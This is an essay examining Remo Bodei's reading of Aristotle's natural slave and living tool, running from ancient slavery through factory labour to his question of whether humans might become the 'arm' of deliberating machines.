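# Remo Bodei on Aristotle's Natural Slave, the Living Tool and Self-Moving Machines

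## Aristotle on slaves as living tools, and the book in which Bodei reads him

Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that if shuttles wove cloth and plectrums played the lyre by themselves, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. He was treating the slave and the self-moving machine as two ways of getting the same work done. The Italian philosopher Remo Bodei (1938–2019) took up this remark in his last book, *Dominio e sottomissione* ("Domination and Submission"), which follows relations of mastery from ancient slavery to artificial intelligence. Bodei asks what happens to command and obedience once machines do the work, and lately some of the thinking, that masters used to get from slaves.

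Aristotle (384–322 BC) came from Stagira, on the border of Macedonia, spent twenty years in Plato's Academy and later taught the young Alexander the Great. Slavery was an ordinary part of his Greek world. According to *La schiavitù e la sua giustificazione* (Fussi, 2020), an essay on Bodei's Greek chapters, slaves worked mainly in farming, mining and housework. Some belonged to the city and others to private owners. An owner could work a slave to exhaustion and break up his slaves' families whenever it suited him.

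### The slave among the household's tools

Aristotle discusses slaves in the first book of the *Politics*, as part of his account of household management. He argues against the view that a king, a statesman, the head of a household and a master of slaves all do the same job with different numbers of subjects. To show that these kinds of rule differ, he divides the city into households, and the household into the pairs of master (*despotes*) and slave, husband and wife, and father and children. In chapter 4, he argues that nobody can live well, or live at all, without necessities, and that running a household, like practising a craft, requires the proper tools, which make up the household's property.

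Aristotle divides tools into lifeless and living ones. A ship's pilot has a lifeless tool in the rudder and a living one in the lookout, because in any craft an assistant counts as a kind of tool. The Greek adjectives are built on *psyche*, which Cornell College's *Aristotle on types of tools* glosses as breath, life or spirit. A lifeless tool (*organon*) is *apsychon*, without *psyche*, and a living one is *empsychon*, with *psyche* inside. For Aristotle, then, a slave is a living possession (*ktema*), and a servant is a tool that ranks ahead of all others, presumably because he picks them up and uses them.

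Piangerelli (2024), in *Schiavitù, natura, barbarie e guerra nella Politica di Aristotele*, traces the exact phrase "living tool", as a description of the slave, to the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle's main treatise on the good life. In the *Politics*, the Greek calls the slave a "living possession", which W. Ellis translates into English as "an animated instrument". The difference matters little, since Aristotle has just said that a possession is a tool for living.

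In the shuttle passage, which follows directly, Aristotle imagines every tool doing its own work and takes his precedents from legend. Daedalus, the craftsman who built the Cretan labyrinth, had supposedly made statues that moved by themselves. Hephaestus, the smith of the gods, had made three-legged stands that, in the line Aristotle quotes from Homer, "of their own accord entered the assembly of the Gods". Such a tool could work by "obeying or anticipating the will of others". A tool that anticipates acts before any order comes; the Italian translation that Bodei quotes, as Fussi reproduces it, describes this as a sort of presentiment.

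A human assistant can follow orders and also act without them. The lookout goes where the pilot sends him, and he warns of rocks without being asked. To make slaves redundant, a tool would have to do the work of the hands, understand orders, and perhaps foresee what the master will want next. The tools of Aristotle's time did none of this, and Bodei reads him as thinking it impossible.

Quotations of the passage tend to stop at the word "slaves", but Aristotle goes on to distinguish ordinary tools, which are for production (*poiesis*), from possessions, which are for action (*praxis*). This distinction determines what sort of tool a slave is. A shuttle produces cloth, whereas a bed or a coat produces nothing beyond its use. Fermani (2024), in *Attività lavorative e ozio intellettuale in Aristotele*, defines *poiesis* as the capacity to produce an object other than the producer. It relies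 on *techne*, the reasoned know-how of a craft. Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, explains that production and action also differ in worth, since production takes its value from its product, while good action is worth choosing for its own sake.

Aristotle then argues that production and action differ in kind and both need tools, so their tools must also differ in kind. Since life is action, not production, and the slave is a tool for living, he concludes that the slave is an assistant in action.

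This classification is easier to accept in a house than in a workshop. Someone who lays the table, heats the water and makes the bed helps the master live his day and leaves no product behind. But the classification doesn't fit well with the example just before it. A shuttle is a tool of production, so one that wove by itself would spare the weaver an assistant, but it is not obvious what it would do for the slave who makes the beds. The lyre is a better example, since a tune leaves no product behind either. The classification is also a poor fit for what slaves did, since many of them worked the land or dug in mines. Fussi credits Bodei with the point that Aristotle says nothing about slaves' productive labour.

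Chapter 4 ends by defining the natural slave. Aristotle writes that a possession is like a part, because a part belongs wholly to something else. The slave belongs entirely to the master, who does not belong to the slave. A slave by nature is therefore a human being who by nature belongs to another, and a possession is a tool for action that can exist apart from its owner. Two chapters later Aristotle calls the slave a living but separated part of the master's body. Fermani draws a harsh conclusion from the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that strictly speaking there can be no justice towards a slave, any more than towards a part of oneself.

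### Who is a slave by nature

Having defined the natural slave, Aristotle asks at the start of chapter 5 whether any exist, or whether all slavery is "a violation of nature". Some people had argued that it is. In chapter 3 he reports their view that the distinction between slave and free exists only by law, not by nature, and that the master's rule is therefore unjust. Fussi names two people who held this view, Alcidamas, a follower of the rhetorician Gorgias, and the comic poet Philemon, and adds that slavery's opponents thought the relation between master and slave rested on sheer violence. Homer and the tragedians did not defend slavery as natural either. In their poems, enslavement is bad luck that falls on people regardless of merit, as it does on Hecuba, who was queen of Troy until the city fell.

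Aristotle answers that ruling and being ruled are found throughout nature. Wherever parts make up a whole, one part rules. The soul rules the body as a master does, and the intellect rules the appetites more as a statesman or king does. Humans rule tame animals, which are safer for it, and men rule women. He concludes that any people who differ from others as much as body differs from soul, and can do nothing better than use their bodies, are slaves by nature and better off under a master. If shuttles and other tools moved by themselves, masters would no longer need slaves, but this would not affect the argument that some people are better off being ruled.

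Aristotle describes twice what the natural slave lacks. In chapter 5, the slave shares in *logos*, the Greek word for both reason and speech, "enough to apprehend, but not to have" it. He can follow someone else's reasoning. Animals cannot, and act on instinct instead. In chapter 13, the slave entirely lacks the deliberative faculty (*bouleutikon*), the power to weigh things up and decide. According to Aristotle, a woman has this faculty but without authority, and a child has it in an immature form. He concludes that a slave needs only a little virtue, enough to keep cowardice or lack of self-control from spoiling his work.

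Fussi finds this paradoxical, because merely understanding an order takes more reason than a living body has by itself, and some slaves worked as teachers and were far better educated than their owners. Aristotle also allows in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a master can be friends with his slave, though only with the slave as a human being. He holds that friendship requires mutual goodwill that both sides know about. Fussi argues that if a slave is capable of this, he is more than a tool, and the thesis that slaves are inferior by nature fails.

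Heath looks for a version of the theory that Aristotle could have believed without contradicting what he knew. Aristotle thought that non-Greeks were, by and large, natural slaves. He also knew that Egyptians had invented mathematics, that Babylonians were good astronomers and that Xerxes' generals had moved an army into Greece. People who do such things plainly reason for themselves. Heath concludes that the natural slave's incapacity is narrow. The slave can reason about techniques and theories and has a notion of what is fine or shameful, but he cannot bring all his considerations together when he decides how to live.

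Heath gives the example of a man who sees someone hungry, wants to help, and has food in front of him that belongs to somebody else. To act well, he has to keep in mind that the food isn't his while trying to help. A natural slave, on this account, can work out how to achieve a single good end but overlook other things that matter. Heath compares this to his own trouble with puzzles about rotated shapes, where he cannot find the answer but sees at once why it is right when shown it.

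Heath does not defend the theory, and says flatly that no human being fits it. His reconstruction is coherent, but Aristotle never states these restrictions explicitly; Heath assembles them from the ethical treatises and from remarks about foreign peoples. If Heath is right, the living tool is much cleverer than the phrase suggests. Such a slave can solve new problems in a craft and organise a campaign, but still depends on someone else to direct his life as a whole.

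Aristotle admits that natural slaves are hard to recognise. He says nature means to give them strong bodies for labour and free people an upright build for public life, "but the opposite often happens", and nobody can see the beauty of a soul. In chapter 6 he makes a larger concession. "Slave" has two senses, because some people are slaves by nature and others by law, under the convention that whatever an army captures belongs to the victors. Many jurists attacked that convention, and Aristotle grants that they are partly right, since the war may have been unjust. Also, if capture alone made someone a slave, people of the highest birth would become slaves as soon as an enemy took and sold them, which nobody would accept. Master and slave have a common interest and can even be friends when nature suits them to their places, but when only law and force hold them together, "the reverse is true".

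Taken at face value, this condemns much of the slavery around him. How much depends on whom he counted as slaves by nature, and scholars disagree about that. Heath takes him to mean most non-Greeks. Piangerelli thinks that Aristotle quotes the poets' equation of barbarian and slave without fully sharing it, and that his own test in chapter 6 is virtue and vice, not ancestry. She also points out that Aristotle freed several of his slaves in his will, including Ambracis, Philon and Olympius. The will is weak evidence about his theory, since a man can free the slaves he knows and still think slavery is justified. Chapter 8 also counts against her reading, because Aristotle there compares war to hunting and calls it naturally just when people whom nature intended to be ruled refuse to submit.

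### Bodei's route to Aristotle

Bodei started from Hegel. Arces (2020), in *Metamorfosi di un rapporto di potere asimmetrico*, a review in a journal of Roman law, traces the book to a 1970s project on "Lordship and Servitude", the chapter of Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* in which two minds fight for recognition and the one that fears death becomes the other's servant. Bodei meant to write a volume on the subordination of some people to others. He kept dropping the project and returning to it for decades, as he admits in a line quoted in Sapienza University of Rome's *Dominio e sottomissione* (2025), a synopsis of the book. Meanwhile he wrote on many other subjects, including Augustine, the passions and déjà vu, which Rigotti (2019) mentions in *Remo Bodei ha lasciato andare la gomena della vita*, part review and part obituary. In 2007 Bodei published an article on the prehistory of Hegel's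 lord and servant, a prehistory to which Aristotle belongs.

In the introduction to *Dominio y sometimiento*, the Spanish translation of his book, Bodei (2022) explains that he selected "exemplary situations" rather than writing a history of slavery, because a full treatment of every form of dependence would become an endless list of points of view. The selection is deliberately discontinuous, and he arranges it like a film montage so that comparing the situations shows how relations of power have changed. He limits the book to "Western" culture, a term he puts in inverted commas. He writes that Aristotle's philosophy marked this culture for millennia, in theory and in practice, through the idea that a minority of people free by nature should govern a majority of slaves by nature.

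A drawback of montage is that two scenes set side by side may resemble each other without one having influenced the other. Aristotle did influence the debate over the Spanish conquest of the Americas, to which Bodei gives a long chapter. The theologians and jurists who disputed whether the Indians were natural slaves were arguing from Aristotle. When Bodei discusses machines, the reader has to ask each time whether he is describing Aristotle's influence or only a resemblance.

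The contents page of the Spanish edition lists five parts and sixteen chapters. Rigotti also calls the part on time the "fifth and last", though Arces counts six parts. Bodei begins with war and slavery, in Greece and then across the Atlantic. The second part covers the slave revolution in Haiti, Hegel, and the possibility of a "hospitable" reason that would include other people without needing an enemy. The third covers machines, from Greek mechanics to the factory. Its key word is *mechane*, which meant a machine or device but also cunning, and the Greeks regarded machines as tricks played on nature. The fourth part, "And the Word Became Machine", is about artificial intelligence. Fondazione Pirelli's *Slaves or masters?*, a short notice of the book, quotes the question behind that title: what would change if the *logos* of John's Gospel had become a machine instead of flesh? The last part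 is about working time and free time, and what people would do with the hours that machines might free up.

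## Bodei's reading: self-weaving shuttles as an impossible condition

Bodei reads Aristotle's remark about self-weaving shuttles as an explanation of why slavery seemed permanent, though anyone who has seen a power loom may take it for a guess about the future. In a phrase that Arces quotes, Bodei writes that slavery could disappear only through an "impossible overturning of the nature of things". On this reading, Aristotle mentions the condition under which masters could do without slaves because he is sure that it will never be met.

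### What free people needed slaves for

Bodei starts from the idea, quoted by Fussi, that no man could fully develop the potential of his nature unless some people provided the "necessary things of existence" and so allowed others to reach the fullness of humanity. Aristotle thought that people became fully human in the city, where they discussed with their equals what was good and just, and took turns at ruling. Someone who grinds grain and hauls water all day has no time for that. According to Sapienza University of Rome's synopsis, Bodei concludes that mastery over slaves was a "pre-political" condition, one that had to be met before free men could engage in politics. Bodei adds in his introduction that the concept of freedom developed in slave-owning societies, and that Aristotle, one of the first to work it out, owned slaves.

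If this is right, somebody or something has to do the work. Free people who took it on would give up the life for which the city exists, and lifeless tools do not move by themselves, so slaves do it. Aristotle returns to the tools in the shuttle passage, but his only examples of self-moving ones come from legend. Fussi agrees with Bodei on this point, calling the automation in the passage an unrealisable fantasy, an exception that confirms the rule.

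Aristotle says only that if tools worked by themselves, masters would not need slaves. He does not say that slavery could end in no other way. Arces, however, reports the overturning of nature as the *only* condition. That follows from Aristotle's claim only if we add that free people cannot do the work themselves and still live well. Aristotle did believe this, so the addition is fair. Baccelli (2024), in *Schiavi per natura, schiavi per legge*, points out that he wanted to exclude even free manual workers from citizenship. But this is a belief about what sort of life is worth living, and someone could reject it even if there were no self-moving tools.

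Bodei also gives a more practical explanation for the lack of machines. In a passage that Fussi quotes, he writes that ancient states often went to war to get workers they could pay with only their keep, and that this was one reason why nobody had much interest in developing machines to replace them. This fits a little awkwardly with the "impossible overturning", because it implies that slavery helped to make a world without slaves look impossible by discouraging people from building machines. The two remarks are compatible if "impossible" describes how things looked to Aristotle and the point about cheap labour is Bodei's own, made with hindsight.

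### The fish that was raw on one side

Bodei suggests that Aristotle may have found the idea in *The Beasts*, a play by Crates of Athens, a comic poet of the generation before Aristophanes. A fragment survives because Athenaeus quoted it in a discussion of slaves in *The Deipnosophists*, a collection of learned dinner conversation from around AD 200.

Two characters are arguing about a world to come. One says nobody will own a slave any more, so everyone, however old, will have to do his own work. The other disagrees, because everything will come when he calls it. The table will lay itself, the kneading-trough will make the dough, and the cup will wash itself. When he calls the fish, it objects that it is still raw on the other side, and he tells it to turn over and baste itself. His opponent then offers hot baths, with water running straight to each private house. Rigotti reports that Bodei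 quotes the end of this speech, where the soap jar will come by itself at once, "and so will the sponge and the sandals!"

Arces remarks that a modern reader sees home automation, and even the internet, in Crates's play. Its resemblance to the shuttle passage matters more here, since in both texts tools obey orders and nobody needs slaves. The resemblance doesn't prove that Aristotle had Crates in mind, because he mentions Daedalus and quotes Homer, but no comic poet, and the joke was common. Athenaeus also quotes Telecleides, in whose *Amphictyons* the streams run with wine and the fish come to people's doors and fry themselves. Crates is the more likely source of the two because his self-moving tools answer the question of who will do the work once nobody owns slaves. Arces calls the play a "possible" source, which seems about right.

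Crates' first speaker also raises the possibility that people might do their own work, which Aristotle leaves out of the shuttle passage. The comic poet Pherecrates, again in Athenaeus, describes a time before slaves when the women of the house ground the corn each morning and the streets rang with the noise of the mills. Athenaeus also cites the historian Timaeus, who wrote that the Locrians and Phocians had kept no household slaves until very recently. Among the Phocians, younger men waited on their elders. When a Phocian called Mnason bought a thousand slaves, people complained that he was depriving the same number of citizens of their living.

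Timaeus calls Mnason a companion of Aristotle. If the story is true, Aristotle had a friend who was in trouble for replacing free workers with slaves, so Aristotle could have pictured a household with neither slaves nor self-moving tools like those of Hephaestus. He could also have drawn on Plato's *Republic*, where, as Fussi notes, citizens do the manual work and scholars still argue over whether the ideal city has slaves at all. So ending slavery required self-moving tools, an impossible condition, only if one also wanted to preserve the masters' leisure.

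### A doctor who gets the doses wrong

Bodei then turns to the natural slave and finds that Aristotle has difficulty explaining why nature would produce people who cannot run their own lives. Part of the answer is climate. According to Arces, Bodei traces this idea to Hippocratic medicine, in which climate acts on people's senses and desires and so shapes their reasoning and virtues. In book VII of the *Politics*, Aristotle says that the peoples of cold regions are brave but short of intelligence and technical skill, while Asians are intelligent but lack courage. The Greeks, he says, live in between and have both qualities.

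The rest of the answer is that nature makes mistakes. Bodei writes that nature, like a bad doctor, "sometimes gets the doses wrong". In Arces' summary, the imperfect results include slaves, women, and people born with physical or mental defects.

Nature can make occasional mistakes, just as a doctor can sometimes give the wrong dose and still be a doctor. But if natural slaves are such mistakes and also the majority, as Bodei's introduction states, then nature goes wrong with most people. The mistakes are also suspiciously useful, because without them nobody would be fit for the work that free people need done.

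Nature's mistakes also undermine Aristotle's attempt to tell slaves and free people apart by their bodies. According to Arces, Aristotle's argument becomes awkward and convoluted when he allows for the exceptions, and Bodei acknowledges this. The difficulty is also practical, since a buyer cannot tell by looking at captives which of them are natural slaves.

According to Fussi, Bodei sees that this can turn an apparent defence of the existing order into a radical criticism of it, since anyone without the body or mind of a master ought by nature to be a slave, and vice versa. Fussi compares Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias*, who says that if a man with enough natural strength trampled on the laws and rose from slave to master, the justice of nature would shine out. She also sees that the criticism is limited, because both Callicles and Aristotle can imagine master and slave changing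 places without doubting that nature divides people into masters and slaves.

Bodei also complains that Aristotle passes over slaves' productive work. Fussi credits Bodei with seeing the ideology in this omission, and explains how it works. Housework leaves nothing lasting, because the rooms get dirty and the family gets hungry again, whereas a potter's vases outlive the potter. If slaves do only work of this kind, it is tempting to conclude that the work is inferior and that the people who do it must be too. This conclusion would be less tempting if Aristotle had considered slaves who did other work. Baccelli mentions some who rowed warships, taught the children of rich families, or were paid to help administer the city.

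### Necessary, but was it just?

According to Fussi, most Greeks did not need a theory of this sort. They could see that slavery was unjust and arbitrary, but they thought it necessary and could not imagine another way of living. She cites the English philosopher Bernard Williams, whose claim in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) was a little different. He thought the Greeks recognised how arbitrary and violent slavery was, but that most of them regarded it as neither just nor unjust because they saw no way of doing without it. Fussi takes the shuttle passage as evidence that the Greeks could not picture an alternative, since the one that occurs to Aristotle is a myth. Timaeus' Phocians suggest that this holds better for a city like Athens, whose way of life already depended on slaves, than for Greeks in general.

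Slavery is necessary if a way of life requires it, but it is just only if the slaves have no grounds for complaint. Homer distinguishes the two. In the *Iliad*, Hector tells his wife Andromache that after the fall of Troy she will carry water and weave at another woman's loom, work that a self-moving shuttle could have done for her. He says that a harsh necessity (*ananke*) will lie on her, but never suggests that she will deserve it.

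Williams criticized Aristotle for wanting slavery to be both necessary and just. *Is Natural Slavery Beneficial?* (Lockwood, 2007) quotes him as saying that "if there is something worse than accepting slavery, it consists in defending it."

The attempt leads back to the paradox of the slave who must reason in order to obey. Fussi traces this paradox to two comparisons. Aristotle likens women to the emotions, which reason governs, but he likens slaves to the body, which is inert unless the soul moves it. He cannot justify masters' violence against slaves if he grants that slaves are fully human, but if he describes them as deficient enough to justify it, his description conflicts with the abilities they need for their work.

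Aristotle concedes that a master can be friends with his slave "as a human being", but this doesn't help much, because the human being and the slave are the same man. A master who wishes his friend well wishes the whole man well, including as a slave. Piangerelli takes a further objection from the Italian scholar Enrico Berti, that natural slavery conflicts with Aristotle's general account of human beings. In the *Categories*, Aristotle says that a substance does not admit of more and less. One man therefore cannot be more of a man than another, so it is hard to see how nature could make some people only partly rational animals.

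In Heath's reconstruction, the natural slave lacks only the ability to weigh all his concerns together. This removes part of the paradox, since such a slave could follow orders and even teach geometry. But it also makes slavery harder to justify. Someone who reasons well about details but plans his life badly could benefit from a good adviser, and perhaps a guardian. That doesn't explain why anyone should own him.

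### Did cowards become slaves?

Bodei thinks that Aristotle also explained historically who became a slave. In a sentence that Fussi quotes, he writes that for Aristotle, war originally divided society into free people and slaves. On this account, war made some men worthy of freedom because they could overcome cowardice in battle or would kill themselves rather than become slaves. The idea is famous from Hegel, but Bodei looks for its origins much earlier. Roman law derived *servus*, "slave", from *servare*, "to preserve", because the slave was a defeated enemy whose life the victor had spared. Bodei's introduction describes war as a sieve that separated men who could both command and obey from men who could only obey.

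His evidence is a passage in *Politics* VII.15, where Aristotle quotes the proverb that there is no leisure for slaves and adds that people who cannot face danger bravely are the slaves of whoever attacks them. Fussi thinks this is a misreading. Aristotle is arguing that a city must be strong in war if its citizens are to enjoy the pursuits of peace. He means armies that contribute to their own defeat by fighting badly, and says nothing about a prisoner choosing between slavery and death. He does not discuss that choice in his account of courage in the *Nicomachean Ethics* either. The brave man there stands firm in battle to defend his city, but Aristotle does not require him to kill himself if he loses. Fussi finds that demand more Roman than Greek, and thinks it would suit a Stoic statesman.

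She also objects that even if cowards deserve defeat and the slavery that comes with it, it doesn't follow that everyone in slavery was once a coward. Andromache and Hecuba had not fought, and the children of slaves never had a choice. Most slaves in Athens were non-Greeks, and from 330 BC a law of the statesman Lycurgus expressly forbade Athenians to enslave other Greeks. If surrender made a man a slave, it is hard to see why a Greek who surrendered should be exempt. An army can also win through numbers, brute force or luck, regardless of the losers' characters. Bodei himself says that states fought wars to obtain cheap workers. In such a war, slavery was part of the reason for fighting, so it can hardly have been a judgement on how bravely the losers fought.

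The passage on climate gives Bodei some support, because Aristotle says there that Asian peoples live under despots because they lack courage. But he is describing the temperament of whole peoples, which no individual earned by surrendering in battle. As Fussi says, Aristotle's barbarian deserves slavery before he has made any choice. Aristotle also says in this passage that northern Europeans have plenty of courage but cannot rule their neighbours, because they lack intelligence. Fussi's reading is more convincing than Bodei's, whose thesis fits the Roman jurists and Hegel, because Aristotle locates the natural slave's defect in his ability to reason.

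### If the shuttles did weave

This leaves Aristotle with two arguments, which Baccelli sets out separately. The first is that slaves are necessary because lifeless tools cannot carry out orders by themselves. The second is that some people are by nature suited to command and others to obey. Williams saw why Aristotle needed the second argument. The first shows that somebody must be a slave, but not who. If it could be anyone, then the people who end up as slaves are there through bad luck and force, as slavery's critics were saying.

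Fussi does not ask what self-moving tools would do to each argument, but the answer follows fairly easily. They would defeat the argument from need. The ordinary Greek who regretted slavery as a harsh necessity would then have no excuse left, but Aristotle would still have the argument from nature. Looms that run by themselves would not make a man better able to direct his own life, so on Aristotle's view a man who cannot do so would still be better off under a master.

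Even so, the argument from nature would be weakened. Aristotle says that master and slave have a common interest, but a master whose tools did everything would gain nothing from a slave and would still have to feed him. If he kept the slave for the slave's own good, he would be acting more like a parent than a *despotes*. Piangerelli also recalls the principle from *Politics* I.8 that nature makes nothing in vain. Aristotle uses it to argue that plants exist for the sake of animals and animals for the sake of humans, and then turns immediately to the people whom nature intended to be ruled. If nobody needed their labour, nature would have given them strong bodies for no purpose. Aristotle could still believe that some people need direction from others, but he would have lost his reason for making them property.

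## From the slave to the machine: where Bodei's pattern holds and where it reverses

Bodei's first example of a later use of Aristotle's argument from nature is the sixteenth-century Spanish debate on the "natural servitude" of the American Indians. As Baccelli recounts, the theologian John Mair called the Indians natural slaves because they were barbarians, and the humanist Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda based a full defence of the conquest on Aristotle's text. Sepúlveda knew that the Aztecs had put up impressive buildings, but he argued that skilled work was no proof of reason, since bees and spiders also build finely. The theologian Francisco de Vitoria granted that the Indians had reason of a kind and lawfully owned their lands, but he also compared them to children whom Spain might have to govern for their own good. Bartolomé de Las Casas, a former colonist who became the Indians' defender,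 used Aristotle against Sepúlveda, arguing that natural servitude requires a lack of judgement close to insanity, whereas the Indians governed themselves better than Castile did. He also argued that forced labour stopped people from using their reason, so what looked like a slave's nature was an effect of slavery. Bodei thinks this debate produced the first theory of human rights, which already contained the seeds of colonialism and of "humanitarian" war.

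### Tricks played on nature

When Bodei turns to machines, he is making a comparison rather than tracing an influence, since nobody built a loom or a computer because of what Aristotle wrote about slaves. He begins with obedience. According to Sapienza University of Rome, people in antiquity could exploit nature only with the help of slaves and animals, which understand orders. A lever can't understand orders and only multiplies the force of the person using it.

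The Greeks and Romans had devices that moved by themselves. Bodei mentions wooden doves that flew on compressed hot air, temple doors that opened unaided and metal statues that played music. These came closest to the self-moving tools of the shuttle passage, but they were meant to amuse or unsettle people and did no useful work. Cranes and catapults were useful, but somebody had to operate them. For Bodei, the first automatic device with an economic purpose was the water mill with a vertical wheel, which relieved slave women of grinding grain by hand near the end of the Roman republic.

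He also argues that the Greeks kept mechanics out of the sciences because they regarded machines as contrivances "against nature". The double meaning of *mechane*, device and ruse, supports him. But Russo (2023), in *Para Physin*, disputes the translation "against nature". His main evidence is the *Mechanica*, the oldest surviving Greek treatise on simple machines, long attributed to Aristotle but probably written by one of his early followers. It opens by saying that people marvel at natural events whose cause they do not know, and at what art brings about *para physin* for human benefit. It explains that nature always acts in the same simple way while human needs vary, so people need art to get what nature alone would not provide.

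Russo points out that the ordinary Greek for "against" is *anti*, whereas *para* primarily means "beside" or "past". On his reading, a machine goes around nature's usual course. A heavy stone does not rise by itself, but a man with a lever can raise it without breaking any law of nature. The rest of the treatise supports this reading, since machines no longer seem marvellous once the reader knows how they work. It explains the balance by the geometry of the circle, then explains the lever, and uses these to explain nearly all the other machines it discusses.

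This weakens Bodei's claim without refuting it. Russo grants that *para* can mean "against" in some phrases, such as "against the laws", and that *mechane* can mean a deception. In *La macchina*, Altini (2018) also finds both meanings, but thinks the approving one began to prevail with the poet Antiphon. The *Mechanica* quotes Antiphon as saying that art gives us victory where nature defeats us. The Greeks could therefore admire a machine as a clever trick without thinking that it violated nature.

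Bodei's turning point is Galileo, who showed that mechanics is rational and that its cunning lies in saving human and animal effort by cheaper means. In the longer version of his *Mecaniche*, Galileo attacks mechanics who believe they can cheat nature by lifting great weights with little force. He says that no force overcomes a resistance greater than itself. A lever only seems to break this rule, because the man using it pushes with less force but must move his end further than the stone rises. Russo observes that Galileo agrees here with the *Mechanica* more than he lets on, since both explain away an apparent miracle. The larger change was in the idea of nature. For an Aristotelian, a natural thing has its source of motion within itself, while a machine's source of motion is outside it. Modern science dropped this distinction and treated nature itself as a machine.

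Engineers could now calculate what a machine would do before they built it. This is important to Bodei's history of command because they could direct natural forces through mathematics, without needing a slave or an ox to understand an order.

### Did slavery hold machines back?

In the passage about war that Fussi quotes, Bodei says unpaid labour was one reason ancient states had little interest in machines. The classicist Moses Finley made a broader case in a 1965 essay on ancient technology, arguing that the Greeks and Romans were slow to invent and even slower to apply their inventions. He blamed landowners' attitudes as well as the supply of dependent labour. The water mill was a favourite example, because it seemed to have spread only centuries after its invention.

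Later scholars, among them Örjan Wikander and Andrew Wilson, used archaeological finds to argue that water mills were already common in the early Roman Empire. At Barbegal, in southern Gaul, sixteen wheels ground grain on a single hillside in the second century AD. Slaves were still plentiful then, as they had been in the late republic, when Rome's wars were filling the slave markets and, by Bodei's own account, the mill first appeared. Cheap slaves may have made some owners less willing to pay for a machine, especially if they had to feed the slaves anyway. But slavery did not stop the Romans from building machines, so Bodei's "one reason" is safer than any claim that slavery caused technical stagnation.

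Bodei is less careful about the opposite effect. In his introduction, he writes that the first Industrial Revolution practically eliminated slavery, which had become economically useless. Ancient slavery had declined long before, without an industrial revolution. Baccelli attributes that decline mainly to the collapse of trade, the end of Roman conquests and the advantages of forms of servitude in which the master did not have to keep his workers alive.

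The cotton industry is an even harder case for Bodei. Spinning machines in Britain used far more raw cotton than hand spinners had, and planters in the American South used slaves to grow much of it and pick it by hand. The enslaved population of the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. Aristotle's condition was that *every* tool should do its own work. If only some tools do, they can increase the need for forced labour at the stages still done by hand.

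Bodei covers this history in a chapter on the American plantations, which includes a section called "Breeding Human Livestock". Sapienza University of Rome summarises him as saying that the slaves' work became even more gruelling in the machine age. He also discusses the revolution in Haiti, where slaves ended their own bondage by fighting, and cites the Global Slavery Index's 2018 figure of 40.3 million people still in slavery. All this suggests that machines made slavery unprofitable in some kinds of work, but that abolishing it also took revolts, wars and laws.

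### The factory worker as living tool

Bodei sees Aristotle's relation between master and slave return in the factory, among people who were legally free. Craft work had combined knowledge and labour, since the potter who shaped the clay also knew what he was making and why. Factory owners divided the work into ever simpler movements and transferred the skill to machines, until the worker had little to do but watch over them. According to Sapienza University of Rome, *logos*, the knowledge of ends and means, now took the form of science and belonged to an impersonal *despotes*, capital, and the worker became capital's living tool.

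Much of this comes from Marx, who argued, in Altini's summary, that large-scale capitalist industry levels individual skills and reduces the worker to an instrument of the machine. A slave knew who his master was. Bodei titles one section of his chapter on wage labour "A Faceless Master", and the phrase fits a system in which even the factory owner has to keep up with competitors.

The parallel with Aristotle holds for the division between directing and executing, but not for its cause. Aristotle blamed the slave's own mind, whereas the factory worker may be able to direct himself but gets no chance to because of how the work is organised. The synopsis quotes the French philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote that the assembly line moves faster than thought and leaves no room for reflection or even daydreaming. Her point is closer to what Las Casas said about forced labour than to anything in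 the *Politics*.

Bodei also compares the worker's condition with the slave's. According to the synopsis, a slave had a small chance of slowing down and could count on his keep, whereas the wage worker was free but his needs drove him harder than any master. The synopsis presents this as worse than slavery, "if one can say so", and the hesitation is justified. Hunger can force someone to accept terrible work, but a factory owner could not sell his workers' children, and a slave's keep guaranteed little when his owner could work him to exhaustion.

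The comparison is more convincing about what happens when a machine takes over the job. An owner has at least a financial reason to look after a slave he has bought, but an employer has no such stake in a worker, who becomes "unsellable", in the synopsis's word, once a machine replaces him. The law could even value a machine as highly as a man's life. During the Luddite revolts, when English textile workers smashed the machinery that threatened their trades, Parliament made breaking a textile frame punishable by death.

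### Blind thoughts

Factory machines replaced muscle and manual skill. Before machines could take over mental work as well, Bodei argues, someone had to notice how much of it people do without attending to its meaning. He credits this insight to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), the German philosopher and mathematician. Leibniz called a thought "blind" when someone uses a symbol without holding in mind what it stands for. His example was a polygon with a thousand equal sides, which a mathematician can reason about even though nobody can picture it clearly. A child doing long division also thinks blindly when she moves digits by rule and gets the right answer without considering at each step what they mean.

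The rules of division depend only on which symbols appear and in what order, so a machine can follow them too. Bodei describes Leibniz's premises as transferring blind thoughts to calculating machines to free the mind for nobler tasks. So far, Aristotle's master would recognise the arrangement, because a tool does the drudgery and its user has time to think.

Bodei's Word that becomes machine, however, does more than arithmetic. Borsari (2020), in *Natura e animalità*, reports that Bodei sees both *logos* and will pass, as algorithms, into devices that can make decisions on their own. The addition of will matters because a pocket calculator only finds answers, and its owner decides what to do with them. A machine that learns from experience and chooses what to do next has taken over something like the deliberative faculty, which Aristotle denied to slaves.

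### Humans as the arm of the machine

On page 298 of the Italian edition, Bodei imagines an artificial *logos* much better than any human at processing information and solving problems, together with an artificial *bouletikon* that decides quickly and precisely. He wonders whether man will become merely "the *organon*, the 'arm'", carrying out what machines have worked out and decided (passage quoted in Baccelli 2020, *Libertà nel lavoro e lavoro asservito*).

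Bodei reverses Aristotle's scheme almost term by term, making the human the tool and the machine the one that deliberates. He raises this as a question and does not predict that it will happen.

The reversal is also incomplete, because the people he describes could still deliberate, only more slowly and less accurately than the machine. They would be less like Aristotle's natural slaves than like women, who in Aristotle's view can deliberate but without authority. A driver who follows every instruction from a navigation system can usually still read a map, and would have to lose that ability to become anything like a natural slave.

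Bodei does worry about such a loss. In another passage that Baccelli quotes, he asks whether constant exposure to blind thoughts "already 'formatted' by others" will dull the mind, weaken the will and dry up the faculty of judgement. The people who handed blind thoughts to machines would then be thinking them again. Leibniz wanted to spare the mind mechanical work so that it could do better work, but a person who accepts ready-made conclusions skips the better work too. If Bodei is right about the danger, people would come to resemble Aristotle's slave through habit rather than by nature.

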